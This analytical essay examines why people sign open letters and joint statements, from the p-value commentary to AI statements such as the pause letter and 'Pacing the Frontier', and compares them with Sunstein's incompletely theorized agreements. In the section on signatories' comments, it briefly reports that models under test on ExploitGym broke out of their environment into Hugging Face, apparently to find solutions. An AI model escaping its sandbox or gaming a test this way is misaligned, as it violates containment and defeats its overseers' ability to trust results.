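In *P-value thresholds*, Mayo (2019) is more concerned about the people who did not sign. The executive director of the American Statistical Association and two co-editors had just made the same recommendation, so a dissenter would have to oppose the association's leading figures as well as hundreds of colleagues. She argues that researchers therefore have a prudent reason to go along, whatever they think of the arguments, and that some will avoid significance tests out of fear. Times Higher Education's *Are open letters an appropriate channel for scientific debate?* reports a later, related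 warning from Ioannidis about "covert coercion" when senior colleagues support a text and junior academics do not sign it.

The surveys can neither confirm nor rule out such pressure, because both teams wrote only to people who had signed and neither asked whether a colleague had encouraged them. Even if the teams had asked, few people would readily admit, perhaps to themselves as well, that they had signed out of deference.

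Mayo also says the survey found that more than half of respondents deny that all of science should exclude significance. This overstates the result, because nearly all of those respondents chose "not necessarily all fields", which leaves open whether the proposal suits other fields.

Opponents could misread the authors as well. In the comments under Mayo's *Hardwicke and Ioannidis, Gelman, and Mayo* (2019), the statistician Brad Efron said the movement to "dump p-values" had appalled him. Greenland answered that he and his colleagues wanted to keep P-values, but wanted people to stop calling them significance levels, stop dividing them into two classes, and stop calling the related ranges of estimates "confidence intervals". The third request had much less support among the signatories than the first two. When Hardwicke and Ioannidis asked about the commentary's alternative name, "compatibility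 interval", 39% of respondents preferred it, 43% had no preference and 16% wanted to keep the old name.

### The pause letter's early signatories

The pause letter covers far more than one statistical convention. The Future of Life Institute opens it by saying that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks to society and humanity, and asks for a pause and six other measures for governing AI.

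The Future of Life Institute explained its demand for a pause in a set of questions and answers dated 31 March 2023. It said the pause would affect only the few companies able to train such systems, and not the products already on the market. "More powerful" could mean trained with more computation than some threshold. The Institute conceded that the other measures would take longer than six months, but hoped the pause would help "channel the political will" to pursue them. It told readers who regarded human-level AI as hype, "That's OK". So even the organisers wanted more from the letter than a pause, and they did not expect supporters to accept all their premises.

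On 29 March, Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories. They included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. Bengio also signed, as his research institute, Mila, announced in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). Most signatories were much less famous, and the public never heard why they signed.

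Struckman and Kupiec asked signatories why they had signed, as part of a course at MIT. They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses they could find and nearly all the early signatories with a connection to MIT, 143 emails in total. Thirty-seven people contributed. The two students spoke to 21 signatories, and others answered in writing. They let the people they quoted read and approve how the paper represented them.

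Almost none of the signatories who were asked had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and several thought it unrealistic or the wrong step. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes described in parts of the letter. Some wanted to reach AI companies, others regulators or the public. Peter Reiner, who works on the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter gave companies cover if they wanted to be cautious. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to reach regulators: "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will." Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave as expected in new situations, would have been happy with public attention even if the moratorium failed.

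The signatories interviewed shared most of the common fears about AI in 2023. Most brought up jobs, with varying degrees of alarm. Alessandro Saffiotti, a roboticist in Sweden, thought developers were building systems too complex for anyone to understand or control. Reiner said a few companies were close to becoming more powerful than the largest states. Camilo Rojas, a researcher at MIT, mentioned the influence a chatbot can have over someone who regards it as a personal coach. Very few raised AI's harm to the environment.

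Signatories also disagreed about what should happen after the letter:

| Signatory | Among his main worries | What he wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Winfield | Careless engineering, badly treated content moderators, wealth that stays with large companies | Regulation on the model of aviation |
| Benjamin Rosman, computer scientist in South Africa | Misinformation, fraud with cloned voices, mass unemployment | Oversight committees, and no public access to the largest models |
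| Phillip Isola, AI researcher at MIT | Weapons and an arms race | He would be more comfortable if development took place only in research |
| Alessandro Perilli | Lost jobs, and one narrow group of people shaping the answers everyone gets | Access for outsiders to check training data and methods, without stopping OpenAI |
| James Koppel, software engineer | The end of humanity | No systems more powerful than GPT-4 at all |

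Perilli and Koppel wanted incompatible things, though both signed a letter asking OpenAI and other companies to stop what they were doing for six months. Perilli did not want any company to stop, while Koppel argued that nobody should build powerful AI if it has even a 1% chance of wiping out humankind. The signatories agreed on less than the letter asked for. They all thought that AI was developing too fast, and none would have left it entirely to the free market.

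### Signing a text one disagrees with

Some signatories, such as Vardi, rejected most of the text. "Doomsday is not upon us," he told Struckman and Kupiec, and he wanted people to deal with present dangers such as political polarisation and the automation of white-collar work. He was also one of three respondents who raised, with varying certainty, the idea of regulating advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons, which would slow development much more than a six-month pause. He disagreed with the letter's reasons, but he shouldn't be counted as a lukewarm supporter of restrictions.

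Baeza-Yates signed even though he rejected both the letter's request and its reasons. He expected it to have an impact because famous people had already signed. His case is a problem for anyone who treats signatures as independent judgments, since the earlier names led him to sign without changing his mind about the text, and his own name might then lead others to sign.

Koppel signed a letter that asked for much less than he wanted. He thought its purpose was to unite as many people as possible around some common ground, and said he would do a lot to persuade even one person to take the risks of AI more seriously. He saw a six-month pause as at least a step in the right direction. Rosman's account is probably the most ordinary. He said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document, but that when he weighed it up, "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe".

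### People who shared the concern and refused

Some people agreed with many of the signatories and still rejected the letter. The Future of Life Institute cited 12 pieces of research to support its warning, BusinessWorld reported. Within days, four experts whose work it had cited expressed concern, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. One of the cited papers was a well-known critique of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote a joint reply quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They agreed that "it is indeed time to act", but wanted people to worry about the exploitative practices of real companies, which were centralising power and increasing inequality, instead of imaginary "powerful digital minds".

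Winfield agreed with much of that. He too was angry about how technology companies treated the people who moderate their content, and about the wealth those companies kept. He signed the letter and the four researchers publicly opposed it, and the reason seems to be that they expected it to have different effects. If the letter made regulators act, Winfield would get some of what he wanted, even though the text dwelt on other dangers. Mitchell thought it promoted priorities that benefited the Institute's supporters. If she was right, every extra signature would make the problems she cared about harder to notice.

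Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, defended the citations by telling Reuters that the Institute claimed only that the people it cited endorsed the sentence in question. That reasonably describes what a citation means, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. The cited researchers' work lent authority to an argument whose emphasis they rejected, and they had no chance to weigh the text's faults against its usefulness, as Rosman did before choosing to sign.

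Yudkowsky and Koppel both believed that the next generation of systems could end in human extinction and that a six-month pause would not prevent it. Koppel saw signing as a way to support a useful first step, while Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little.

Some people who feared extinction from AI signed and others didn't, and the same was true of people who feared its present harms. Their fears are therefore not enough to predict who signed. The decision also depended on how much disagreement with a text they could tolerate and what they expected it to achieve.

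### How far the replies can be trusted

Nobody knows how the signatories who replied differ from those who didn't. Hardwicke and Ioannidis point out that enthusiasts might answer a survey to restate their support or ignore it as needless questioning. In their survey, 17% of respondents had signed on the basis of the summary, but the share among all 854 signatories could be as low as 5%, if none of the 606 who didn't reply had done so, or above 75%, if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone cannot rule them out. Diaz-Quijano and colleagues received replies from 21% of the men they surveyed and only 7% of the women. They got similar results after adjusting for sex and country, but that would not correct for a difference in enthusiasm. Since both surveys were anonymous, nobody can tell how many people answered both.

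Ioannidis had publicly opposed the *Nature* commentary and edited the journal that published his survey. He and Hardwicke disclosed this, registered their plan in advance, published their data and revised the paper after comments from the commentary's authors. The multiple-choice format also makes the counts hard to bias, although the answers can still be given strained interpretations, such as the one about the septic shock trial.

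The paper by Struckman and Kupiec is weaker evidence. It is a student paper that had not been peer-reviewed, as they say on the first page, and about a quarter of the people they wrote to took part. The signatories among them had all signed early, and the Institute had approached many of them personally before publication. They may have little in common with the tens of thousands who signed later on a website. The paper reports what "many" or "several" people thought and rarely gives a number. It also quotes a few people who were not signatories, including a former Microsoft executive, so one can't simply count the quotations.

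Struckman and Kupiec held nearly all their conversations between four and seven weeks after the date of the letter. By then respondents had seen the reaction to it and could easily say they had never expected a pause. Some may have been more hopeful on the day they signed.

Forty-three scientists told Hardwicke and Ioannidis that they had signed on the basis of a summary, and Vardi allowed two students to print that he disagreed with almost every line of the statement he had signed. It is therefore wrong to assume that every signatory of either statement read and accepted the whole text, whatever the majority who did not reply would have said. However, we cannot tell from the replies how common such cases are.

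The two groups gave similar motives. Of the *Nature* respondents, 83% had wanted to draw attention to the argument, and Struckman and Kupiec found that all the pause letter signatories they interviewed had some hope of improving public understanding of AI. Signatories in both groups seem to have considered what their name would achieve as well as whether they believed the text. The *Nature* signatories largely accepted their commentary but disagreed about its scope, whereas several of the pause letter's signatories rejected its reasons, its demand or both. This may be because the pause letter covered a wider range of subjects, but it may also be because its signatories were interviewed, which gave them time to list their objections, while the *Nature* signatories answered an anonymous questionnaire.

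Organisers could learn much more with little effort by using the form that people already fill in to sign online to ask which parts of the text they endorse and whether they have read it. Everyone on the list would then have answered before the reaction to the letter could affect their memory.

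## How have AI statements since the pause letter dealt with differing reasons?

After the pause letter, the organisers of AI statements mostly wrote shorter texts, which left people less to disagree with. The Center for AI Safety published a single sentence in 2023, and the Future of Life Institute did the same in 2025. In March 2026 a coalition of organisations endorsed a list of principles, and in July 2026 employees of AI companies made one request of the US government.

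| Statement | Assertion | Request | Left out | Who could sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement (May 2023) | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI deserves the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war | None | How likely extinction is, how it might happen, what to do about it | Heads of AI companies, and people who want those companies to stop |
| Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) | Nobody should build superintelligence under present conditions | A prohibition until scientists agree that it is safe and the public accepts it | Who enforces the prohibition and who decides when to lift it | People who would never allow superintelligence, and people who would allow it once it is safe |
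| Pro-Human AI Declaration (March 2026) | Humans should stay in charge of AI | Support for a set of shared principles | Each organisation's own reasons | Organisations that work for quite different causes |
| "Pacing the Frontier" (July 2026) | AI may soon automate AI research, and progress could then outrun human control | US support for an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI | Whether to slow down, when, and by how much | People who want a slowdown now, and people who doubt that one will ever be needed |

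### The extinction statement

The extinction statement's core claim is that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had signed it when Roose (2023) reported on it in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*.

Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that he wanted to unite experts who might disagree about the specific risks or how to prevent them. He thought a menu of thirty possible interventions would have diluted the message. Meyer (2023) reports in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* that Hendrycks also worried people would object to small details in a longer text.

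Hendrycks also believed that many people in the field feared the worst but said so only in private, and he called the statement a "coming-out" for some industry leaders. People can admit to a worry without proposing a remedy, so the Center could leave policy out and still give them a way to voice their fears publicly.

Signatories did not have to agree on how likely extinction was. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had refused to sign the pause letter, signed this statement. In Fast Company's *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI*, he called the sentence "a tent large enough to include me" because, he said, it sounds true whether you think the problem is more or less under control or expect AI to kill everyone by default.

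They could disagree just as widely about what to do. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, favoured government licences for the largest models and an international agency like the one for atomic energy, whereas Yudkowsky wanted developers to stop. The environmentalist Bill McKibben's reason had little to do with AI itself. He told Meyer that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it might deal with one of these challenges in time.

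Signatories can disagree even about the word "priority". If two signatories simply want AI treated the same way as pandemics and nuclear war, the one who thinks governments do far too little about those risks has asked for less than the one who thinks they do about enough.

Meyer suspects that the lack of detail attracted the company heads because it let them advertise the power of their technology without accepting any limit on it. Altman had complained that the pause letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", and then signed a sentence with no nuance. But he had called for regulation before the US Senate that same month, so he was apparently willing to discuss limits in public. His signature can't settle which explanation is right, because signing would have required no sacrifice from him either way.

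The organisers went beyond the sentence in their own publicity. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) described top scientists as warning of a risk of extinction "on Scale with Nuclear War". This could easily mean that the two dangers are about equally large, but the signatories had agreed only that both deserve priority. Hendrycks also said in the release that the harms AI already causes need attention. Signatories had signed neither the headline nor this addition, and a signatory might object to the first and welcome the second.

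The sentence was vague, but it still excluded some people. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, had not signed by the day of publication, nor had any other Meta leader. Emily Bender, one of the researchers who had objected when the Future of Life Institute cited their work in the pause letter, wrote that people should worry about the real harms companies do in the name of AI, "not abt Skynet", the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. She objected to the subject itself, so rewording a sentence about extinction would not have satisfied her.

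### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task. The prohibition would stay in place until a "broad scientific consensus" holds that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The statement keeps this call separate from a paragraph of context that lists concerns including economic obsolescence, lost liberties, national security and extinction, so a signatory can support the call while holding only one of these concerns.

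The organisers deliberately assembled a mixed list of names. Fortune (2025) noted that Prince Harry and his wife Meghan had signed alongside computer scientists, evangelical leaders and the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, also signed. A commenter under the LessWrong post *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence* thought that the organisers had secured some of the major names before circulating the text more widely. By late July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures.

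The Institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes signatories who differ over whether anyone should ever build superintelligence. The Institute's website now dates the release to March 2026. Yoshua Bengio explains what researchers must work out "to safely advance toward superintelligence", so he seems to expect that the conditions could be met. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore calls its creation immoral and "completely unnecessary", and the historian Yuval Noah Harari also considers it unnecessary. Bengio and Moore want the same thing as long as neither condition holds. If scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, Bengio might want to go ahead, but Moore would presumably still object.

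Two other signatories understood the sentence in ways its wording hardly supports. Stuart Russell wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", and that it merely proposed adequate safety measures. His reading covers the first condition but not the second, which would forbid even a perfectly safe system until the public wanted it. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that grooms children and serves advertisements, and wrote that this is what big companies mean by superintelligence. But a company could sell consumer products like these without building anything that meets the Institute's definition.

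In the blog post *The perpetual technological cage*, a signatory gives a third reason, arguing that without a global consensus everyone would share the risks of superintelligence but not the gains. This objection is about fairness, so proof that the technology was safe would not answer it, although strong public support around the world might.

Critics objected to the statement's terms. According to Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Dean Ball, who would sign "Pacing the Frontier" nine months later, called the statement counterproductive and silly. Ball argued that a worldwide prohibition would need a global enforcement body, which would itself be dangerous. He thought any version precise enough to apply "would not feel nice to sign". Sriram Krishnan, then an adviser on AI at the White House, agreed and described the statement as a letter for stopping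 AI altogether.

The defenders did not claim that the terms were precise. The blogger Scott Alexander argued that people may declare what they care about first and work out the plans later. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, pointed out that campaigners rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice. Another difference is that nobody can yet point to a superintelligence, whereas reformers could point to a ten-year-old in a mine, whom any sensible definition would have covered.

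Ball's most surprising objection was to the conditions. He said he would have stayed silent if the signatories had simply declared that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He objected to waiting for proof of safety because he could not see how research would continue in the meantime. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, had assumed that the drafters added the conditions to win over people like Ball. Zvi, who also signed, doubts that Ball would have kept quiet about a permanent ban. If Ball was right about himself, the conditions turned away a reader they were apparently meant to win over.

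The drafters also didn't specify who judges whether the conditions hold, or what share of scientists makes a "broad" consensus. In a poll the Institute published alongside the statement, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the present lack of regulation. Tegmark concluded from the second figure that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, because the 95% includes everyone who didn't choose that one answer, including people with no opinion.

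### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The organisers of the two one-sentence statements got people with different reasons to sign by leaving things out, but a list of principles can also bring allies together by including more. A union may care mainly about a principle on work, a parents' group about one on children, and a safety group about one on keeping control of advanced systems. Each accepts the other principles in return for support for its own, as long as it has no serious objection to them. In the earlier example of five clauses, every added clause reduced the number of signatures because the people invited judged each clause alone. But an organisation that trades support in this way might refuse a short list that omits its cause and sign a longer one that includes it.

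*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* displayed 42 logos on its website, and few of these organisations would normally appear together:

- The unions include the American Federation of Teachers and SAG-AFTRA, which represents film and television performers, as well as the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American federation of unions.
- Two of the religious bodies are the Congress of Christian Leaders and the G20 Interfaith Forum Association.
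- The Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and Pause AI work on the dangers of advanced AI.
- Others campaign on consumer protection, democracy, online hate or the safety of children, for instance Public Citizen, Common Cause and Parents RISE!.

The broad aim of keeping humans in charge of AI suits all of them. A teachers' union can take it to mean that software should not replace teachers, while ControlAI can take it to mean that nobody should build machines that escape human control. One can want either without the other. If a government banned superintelligence but let schools replace half their staff with today's software, the safety groups would get much of what they wanted and the teachers would get nothing.

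The number of logos is a poor measure of the coalition's size. Common Cause appears twice, for the national organisation and its California branch, and a foundation with a handful of staff takes up as much room as a union with a very large membership. The logos do show the coalition's range, which can help a politician judge whether the cause is partisan.

### The text of "Pacing the Frontier"

"Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organise it. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies.

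Unlike the extinction statement, it contains an argument. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) the signatories reason as follows:

1. The leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.
2. Nobody can predict exactly how much this would speed up progress, but capabilities might advance beyond people's ability to understand or control them.
3. Society may therefore need the option to buy time, in order to deal with new risks and strengthen security and oversight.
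4. Competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone.
5. The world lacks the tools to pace progress across all of them.

The signatories then ask the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they do not ask anyone to slow down now.

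The drafters hedged nearly every step of the argument, writing that companies "could be" close to automation and that society "may need" more time. A signatory who thinks a slowdown is unlikely to be needed can accept this, because the request depends only on there being some chance of needing one. Suppose that developing the tools takes 1 unit of resources and that having them would save 50 units if a slowdown became necessary. Anyone who puts the chance of that above 2% should support the effort, whether the estimate is 3% or 90%.

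Someone who fears the tools gets a different result. If she sees a 10% chance that a government would abuse them, and thinks the abuse would also cause a loss of 50 units, the expected loss rises from 1 unit to 6. She should then sign only if she puts the chance of needing a slowdown above 12%. So people can easily accept the request even if they disagree about the danger of AI, but it is harder to accept if they distrust whoever would hold the tools.

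The wording about governments is similarly flexible. Christian Ryan, a foreign national at Anthropic, commented that American support was essential for "the liberties of the free world". An anonymous OpenAI employee wanted an international effort not tied to any single country. A request that the United States support an international effort partly satisfies both, though they may want different people in charge of it.

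### What the signatories' comments reveal

The organisers let signatories add a personal comment, but few did. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a plain-text copy of the list saved on GitHub, recorded 1,134 signatories on 28 July, of whom 70 (6%) had commented. A day later the site listed 1,171 names and 76 comments. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reported 1,324 names by 2 August.

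The 70 signatories who commented are not representative of the rest. Meta employees made up about 5% of the signatories but wrote 20% of the comments, perhaps because signing was more unusual there and the few who signed had more to explain. Of the 267 people who signed anonymously, only five commented. People who comment under their own names also know that their employers and colleagues can read what they write, which may discourage both the harshest views of the industry and the strongest doubts about the statement.

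Still, the comments illustrate all four ways in which signatories' reasons can differ: compatible evidence, conflicting beliefs, values and purposes.

**Compatible evidence.** Dawn Song, a computer security expert and a vice-president for AI research at Meta, based her comment on two tests, CyberGym and ExploitGym. She wrote that they show AI agents can find and exploit weaknesses in real software, which could enable large-scale attacks. An incident that same month illustrated her point. According to The Decoder, which drew on OpenAI's own description, models that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently in search of the solutions.

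Others wrote about what they saw at work. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first and largest stage of training for Anthropic's models, reported that the models do more of the work on their successors every month. His colleague Alex Cloud said he no longer writes code himself, though he did a year earlier. Ethan Perez, also at Anthropic, described safety teams rushing every few months to prevent some new risk. Song, Joseph, Cloud and Perez gave compatible reasons, and each reason makes the others a little stronger.

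**Conflicting beliefs.** On several questions the commenters cannot all be right:

| Question | One signatory | Another signatory |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI developing too fast already? | Jeremy Hadfield, Anthropic: the pace is not yet dangerous | Max Kaufmann, Anthropic: it is too fast, and he is "quite scared" |
| Can a collective slowdown do harm? | Luke Bennett, Anthropic: there is nothing to lose | Danny Sawyer, Google: without proper care it could do more harm than good |
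| What is missing? | Mathieu Lariviere, Meta: coordination, not knowledge | Xerxes Dotiwalla, Google: a way to test whether an AI will keep behaving well when it matters |
| How good are the best models at hacking? | Dawn Song, Meta: they can exploit real weaknesses | An anonymous Meta employee: people have exaggerated their advanced abilities |

The third disagreement would matter most if the tools existed. If Dotiwalla is right, a slowdown helps by giving researchers time to invent better tests. But Lariviere thinks companies' present incentives reward capabilities whatever the consequences, and if he is right, the extra time would help little unless those incentives also changed.

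Song and her anonymous colleague both worry about AI hacking, but for different reasons. Song is worried because the models are good at it. Her colleague thinks even mediocre models could attack badly protected hospitals day and night, because the need for human labour used to limit such attacks. The colleague's reason would still hold if Song's test results turned out to be inflated.

Sawyer is a harder case because he expects deliberate pacing, which the tools are meant to support, to be extremely difficult. He signed because, if somebody attempts it, he would rather they use a method researched and planned in advance than improvise one in a crisis. The Decoder reports that he thinks pacing could do more harm than good, but omits his condition that this applies to pacing done without proper care. With that condition, his doubt is a reason to do what the signatories ask. Song argues similarly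 that pacing may never be necessary and could backfire if badly designed, so someone should design it properly beforehand.

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped the tools would not be "expansive or excessive", and did not know what form they should take or whether automated AI research was the right thing, or the only thing, for the government to learn to pace. Joseph Krisciunas, also at OpenAI, called his endorsement conflicted because he firmly opposes rules that established companies shape in their own favour and is wary of what any government might do with such powerful technology. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, a smaller AI company, complained that many proposals for a pause would put control of AI in a few hands. He wanted people to start work early on a mechanism that does not let one actor "own the future".

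Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation immediately, and named workers, democratic institutions and the environment among those at risk. A law strong enough to satisfy her might well seem excessive to Achiam. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while its competitors advance.

Some of these differences may be about facts. Krisciunas might accept more government power if he trusted governments more, and Surraco might accept less if she thought voluntary commitments worked. But no test of an AI model could settle how much liberty to give up for how much safety, or how much an American lead is worth.

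John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need ways to coordinate. He added that he would like the laboratories to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. The Decoder presents this as a preference for voluntary action over government action, but Schulman wrote that he would "also" like to see voluntary action, so he may want both. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, extended the point about common knowledge, writing that coordination becomes possible once people in China, the United States and the various laboratories see that the others also want to slow down.

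Klingner assumed that the other signatories want to slow down, but their signatures don't show that. The careful wording was supposed to prevent people from reading all 1,134 names as votes for a slowdown. At least four commenters, including Klingner, clearly favoured one. David Clyde of OpenAI was afraid of every path he could see that didn't include a slowdown in the near future, and Leo Gao, also at OpenAI, thought survival depended on it. Hadfield and Song wanted only the option. Grace Atwood of Anthropic defined slowing down in her own way, as shifting effort towards safety rather than doing less research and development.

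Robert O'Callahan, the developer who argued for the pause on his blog in 2023, was working at Google by 2026 and signed the new statement. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (O'Callahan, 2026), he writes that he signed because "I agree with the statement". He also rejects the suspicion that signatories wanted to advertise their companies' products or keep out competitors, and vouches for the sincerity of those he knows personally. His word is decent evidence about the signatories he knows, but weaker evidence about the whole list of more than a thousand people.

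Achiam thought the matter worth serious consideration, Sawyer wanted careful planning and Schulman wanted companies to begin at once. Each of them could support an effort to develop tools, but they had not agreed on when anyone should use them. The Decoder concluded from the comments that signing did not mean agreement, which is too strong if "agreement" means agreement with the request.

The website's layout made the group look more moderate than some of its members were. On 29 July, the organisers had placed comments by Schulman, Song and three others on why they signed directly below the statement, and none of the five called for an immediate slowdown. The comment by Gao, who thought the world was "locked in a deadly race", was further down.

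### Letters on the other side

People who oppose warnings or restrictions also write joint statements, and they face the same drafting problem. In July 2023 the British Computer Society, the professional body for computing in the United Kingdom, published an open letter that called AI a force for good and denied that it was an existential threat to humanity. Someone could sign it because she thinks superintelligence is impossible, because she thinks engineers will keep it under control, or because she fears that talk of extinction distracts from the harms she studies. If superintelligence began to look possible, only the first reason would no longer hold.

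Three years later, on 24 July 2026, Microsoft led a letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Open-weight models are models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Willison counts 235 companies and organisations among the signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. He reads the letter as an attempt to stop the US government from banning or limiting such models on safety grounds.

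People could support the statement for different reasons. The signatories warn that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, that a few providers would become single points of failure, and that competition would suffer. They also defend distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. The Linux Foundation exists to promote open software, while Nvidia sells chips and gains from having many customers who run their own models. Their signatures alone don't show which of these arguments mattered to either.

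OpenAI signed the open-weights letter after its publication and endorsed "Pacing the Frontier" within days. Anthropic endorsed only "Pacing the Frontier". In Anthropic's own statement on open-weight models, published on 27 July, Amodei warned of misuse by attackers and authoritarian governments and called for action against industrial-scale distillation. He also said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights, so the two companies may be closer on that question than the lists of signatories suggest.

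A person could sign both letters without contradicting herself. O'Callahan even argues that open models support the case for pacing, because the leading Chinese companies publish theirs and everyone would notice if they stopped, which makes it easier for Americans to trust them in an agreement. But nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so a government that wanted to pace AI might have to restrict the release of the most capable open models. "Pacing the Frontier" leaves that choice to whoever develops the tools.

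## Can people agree on a conclusion without agreeing on the reasons?

"Pacing the Frontier" asks for tools to pace AI development and leaves others to decide when to use them. Legislators and judges make agreements like this all the time. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls them incompletely theorized agreements, and he doubts that any legal system could work without them.

### Agreeing on a principle and agreeing on an outcome

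Sunstein (1994) observes in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* that people rarely theorize any subject completely, by accepting both a general theory and the steps that lead from it to a concrete conclusion. Most groups agree at one level and leave the others open.

People sometimes agree on a general principle but not on how to apply it. For example, people agree that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion. When American legislators set up regulatory agencies, they could often agree only that regulation should be "feasible" or should provide "a margin of safety". Officials who had taken no part in the agreement then had to work out what those terms required.

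In other cases people agree on an outcome but not on the theory behind it. One person wants to protect endangered species because she thinks we have duties to nature, another because those species keep ecosystems stable, and a third because an obscure plant might yield a medicine. Sunstein is most interested in agreements of this kind, especially among judges. Several judges might vote to uphold *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 abortion decision that the Supreme Court has since overruled, because one respects precedent, another cares about women's equality and a third about privacy. The judges would usually also agree on a low-level principle, a narrow reason compatible with several grand theories without being derived from any one of them.

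The signatories of the extinction statement agree on the principle that AI should be a priority but disagree about what that involves, so a reader can't tell what they would do. The pause letter is closer to an agreement on an outcome, since it demands a fairly specific action that people wanted for unrelated reasons. A reader of the letter can't tell which of its reasons mattered to whom.

Sunstein's best example of a group that set its theories aside is the United States Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for criminal sentences. Some people urged them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserves, but the members disagreed about the ranking. Others urged them to choose the sentences that would best deter crime, but nobody had detailed enough evidence. The members settled on the average sentences that judges had given in the past. Stephen Breyer, who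 served on the commission and later joined the Supreme Court, explained that there were "such good arguments all over the place pointing in opposite directions".

Sunstein gives seven reasons for valuing agreements like this. The most obvious is that people who will never share a theory can still decide something. They can also show each other respect, because they don't have to attack a colleague's deepest convictions to settle a case that doesn't depend on them. People on the losing side "lose a decision, but not the world", since the judges have not rejected their whole outlook. Leaving the theory open also makes it easier to change views later. A court that had already fixed a full theory of equality would have found it harder to see later that other groups deserved protection too. His remaining reasons are that a single theory is usually too crude for all the values at stake, that judges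 are busy, and that they must build on many old decisions that no single theory fits.

Most of this suits a court better than an open letter. A judge has to decide her case, whereas a researcher who dislikes a letter's reasoning can decline to sign. Sunstein also sees no objection to large theories in democratic politics, and points out that they played a role in the women's movement and the New Deal. So a judge who avoids theory gives up something she was not supposed to rely on much anyway, while campaigners who leave out their reasons lose a chance to persuade people.

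Sunstein admits other limits too. People can agree on a bad rule, such as his hypothetical ban on anyone under twenty working. The Sentencing Commission averaged past sentences, which may have preserved the ignorance or prejudice of the judges who gave them. And some firm beliefs deserve a challenge, such as those that rest on a demonstrable mistake of fact. This matters for letters on AI because their signatories often disagree about facts, and an organiser who avoids the subject to keep every signatory leaves their mistakes uncorrected. In an article a year later, quoted at length in Legal Theory Lexicon's *Overlapping Consensus & Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (2004), Sunstein adds that agreements on a principle can hide large disagreements about particular cases.

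### The National Commission

The most famous case of agreement without shared reasons is the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, which the US Congress set up after well-publicised abuses in medical research and which worked from 1974 to 1978. Its eleven members included Catholics and secular humanists. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who was on its staff, watched them agree even on quite detailed recommendations, though the Catholics justified these with Catholic principles and the humanists with humanist ones. *The Value of Consensus* (Benjamin, 1995) quotes Toulmin's conclusion that "they could not agree why they agreed about it".

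Albert Jonsen, one of the commissioners, later told much the same story with Toulmin in a book defending casuistry, the method of comparing new cases with ones that already have a settled answer. On their account, the commissioners were surer of their judgments about kinds of research than of any principle, so the principles can't have convinced them.

Critics reply that the Commission did agree on principles. Congress had instructed it to identify some, and in 1978 it published three in the *Belmont Report*. Respect for persons requires researchers to obtain informed consent, beneficence requires them to weigh risks against benefits, and justice governs whom they may choose as subjects. *Public Moral Discourse*, a chapter in the same volume as Benjamin's essay, describes the recommendations as resting on these principles.

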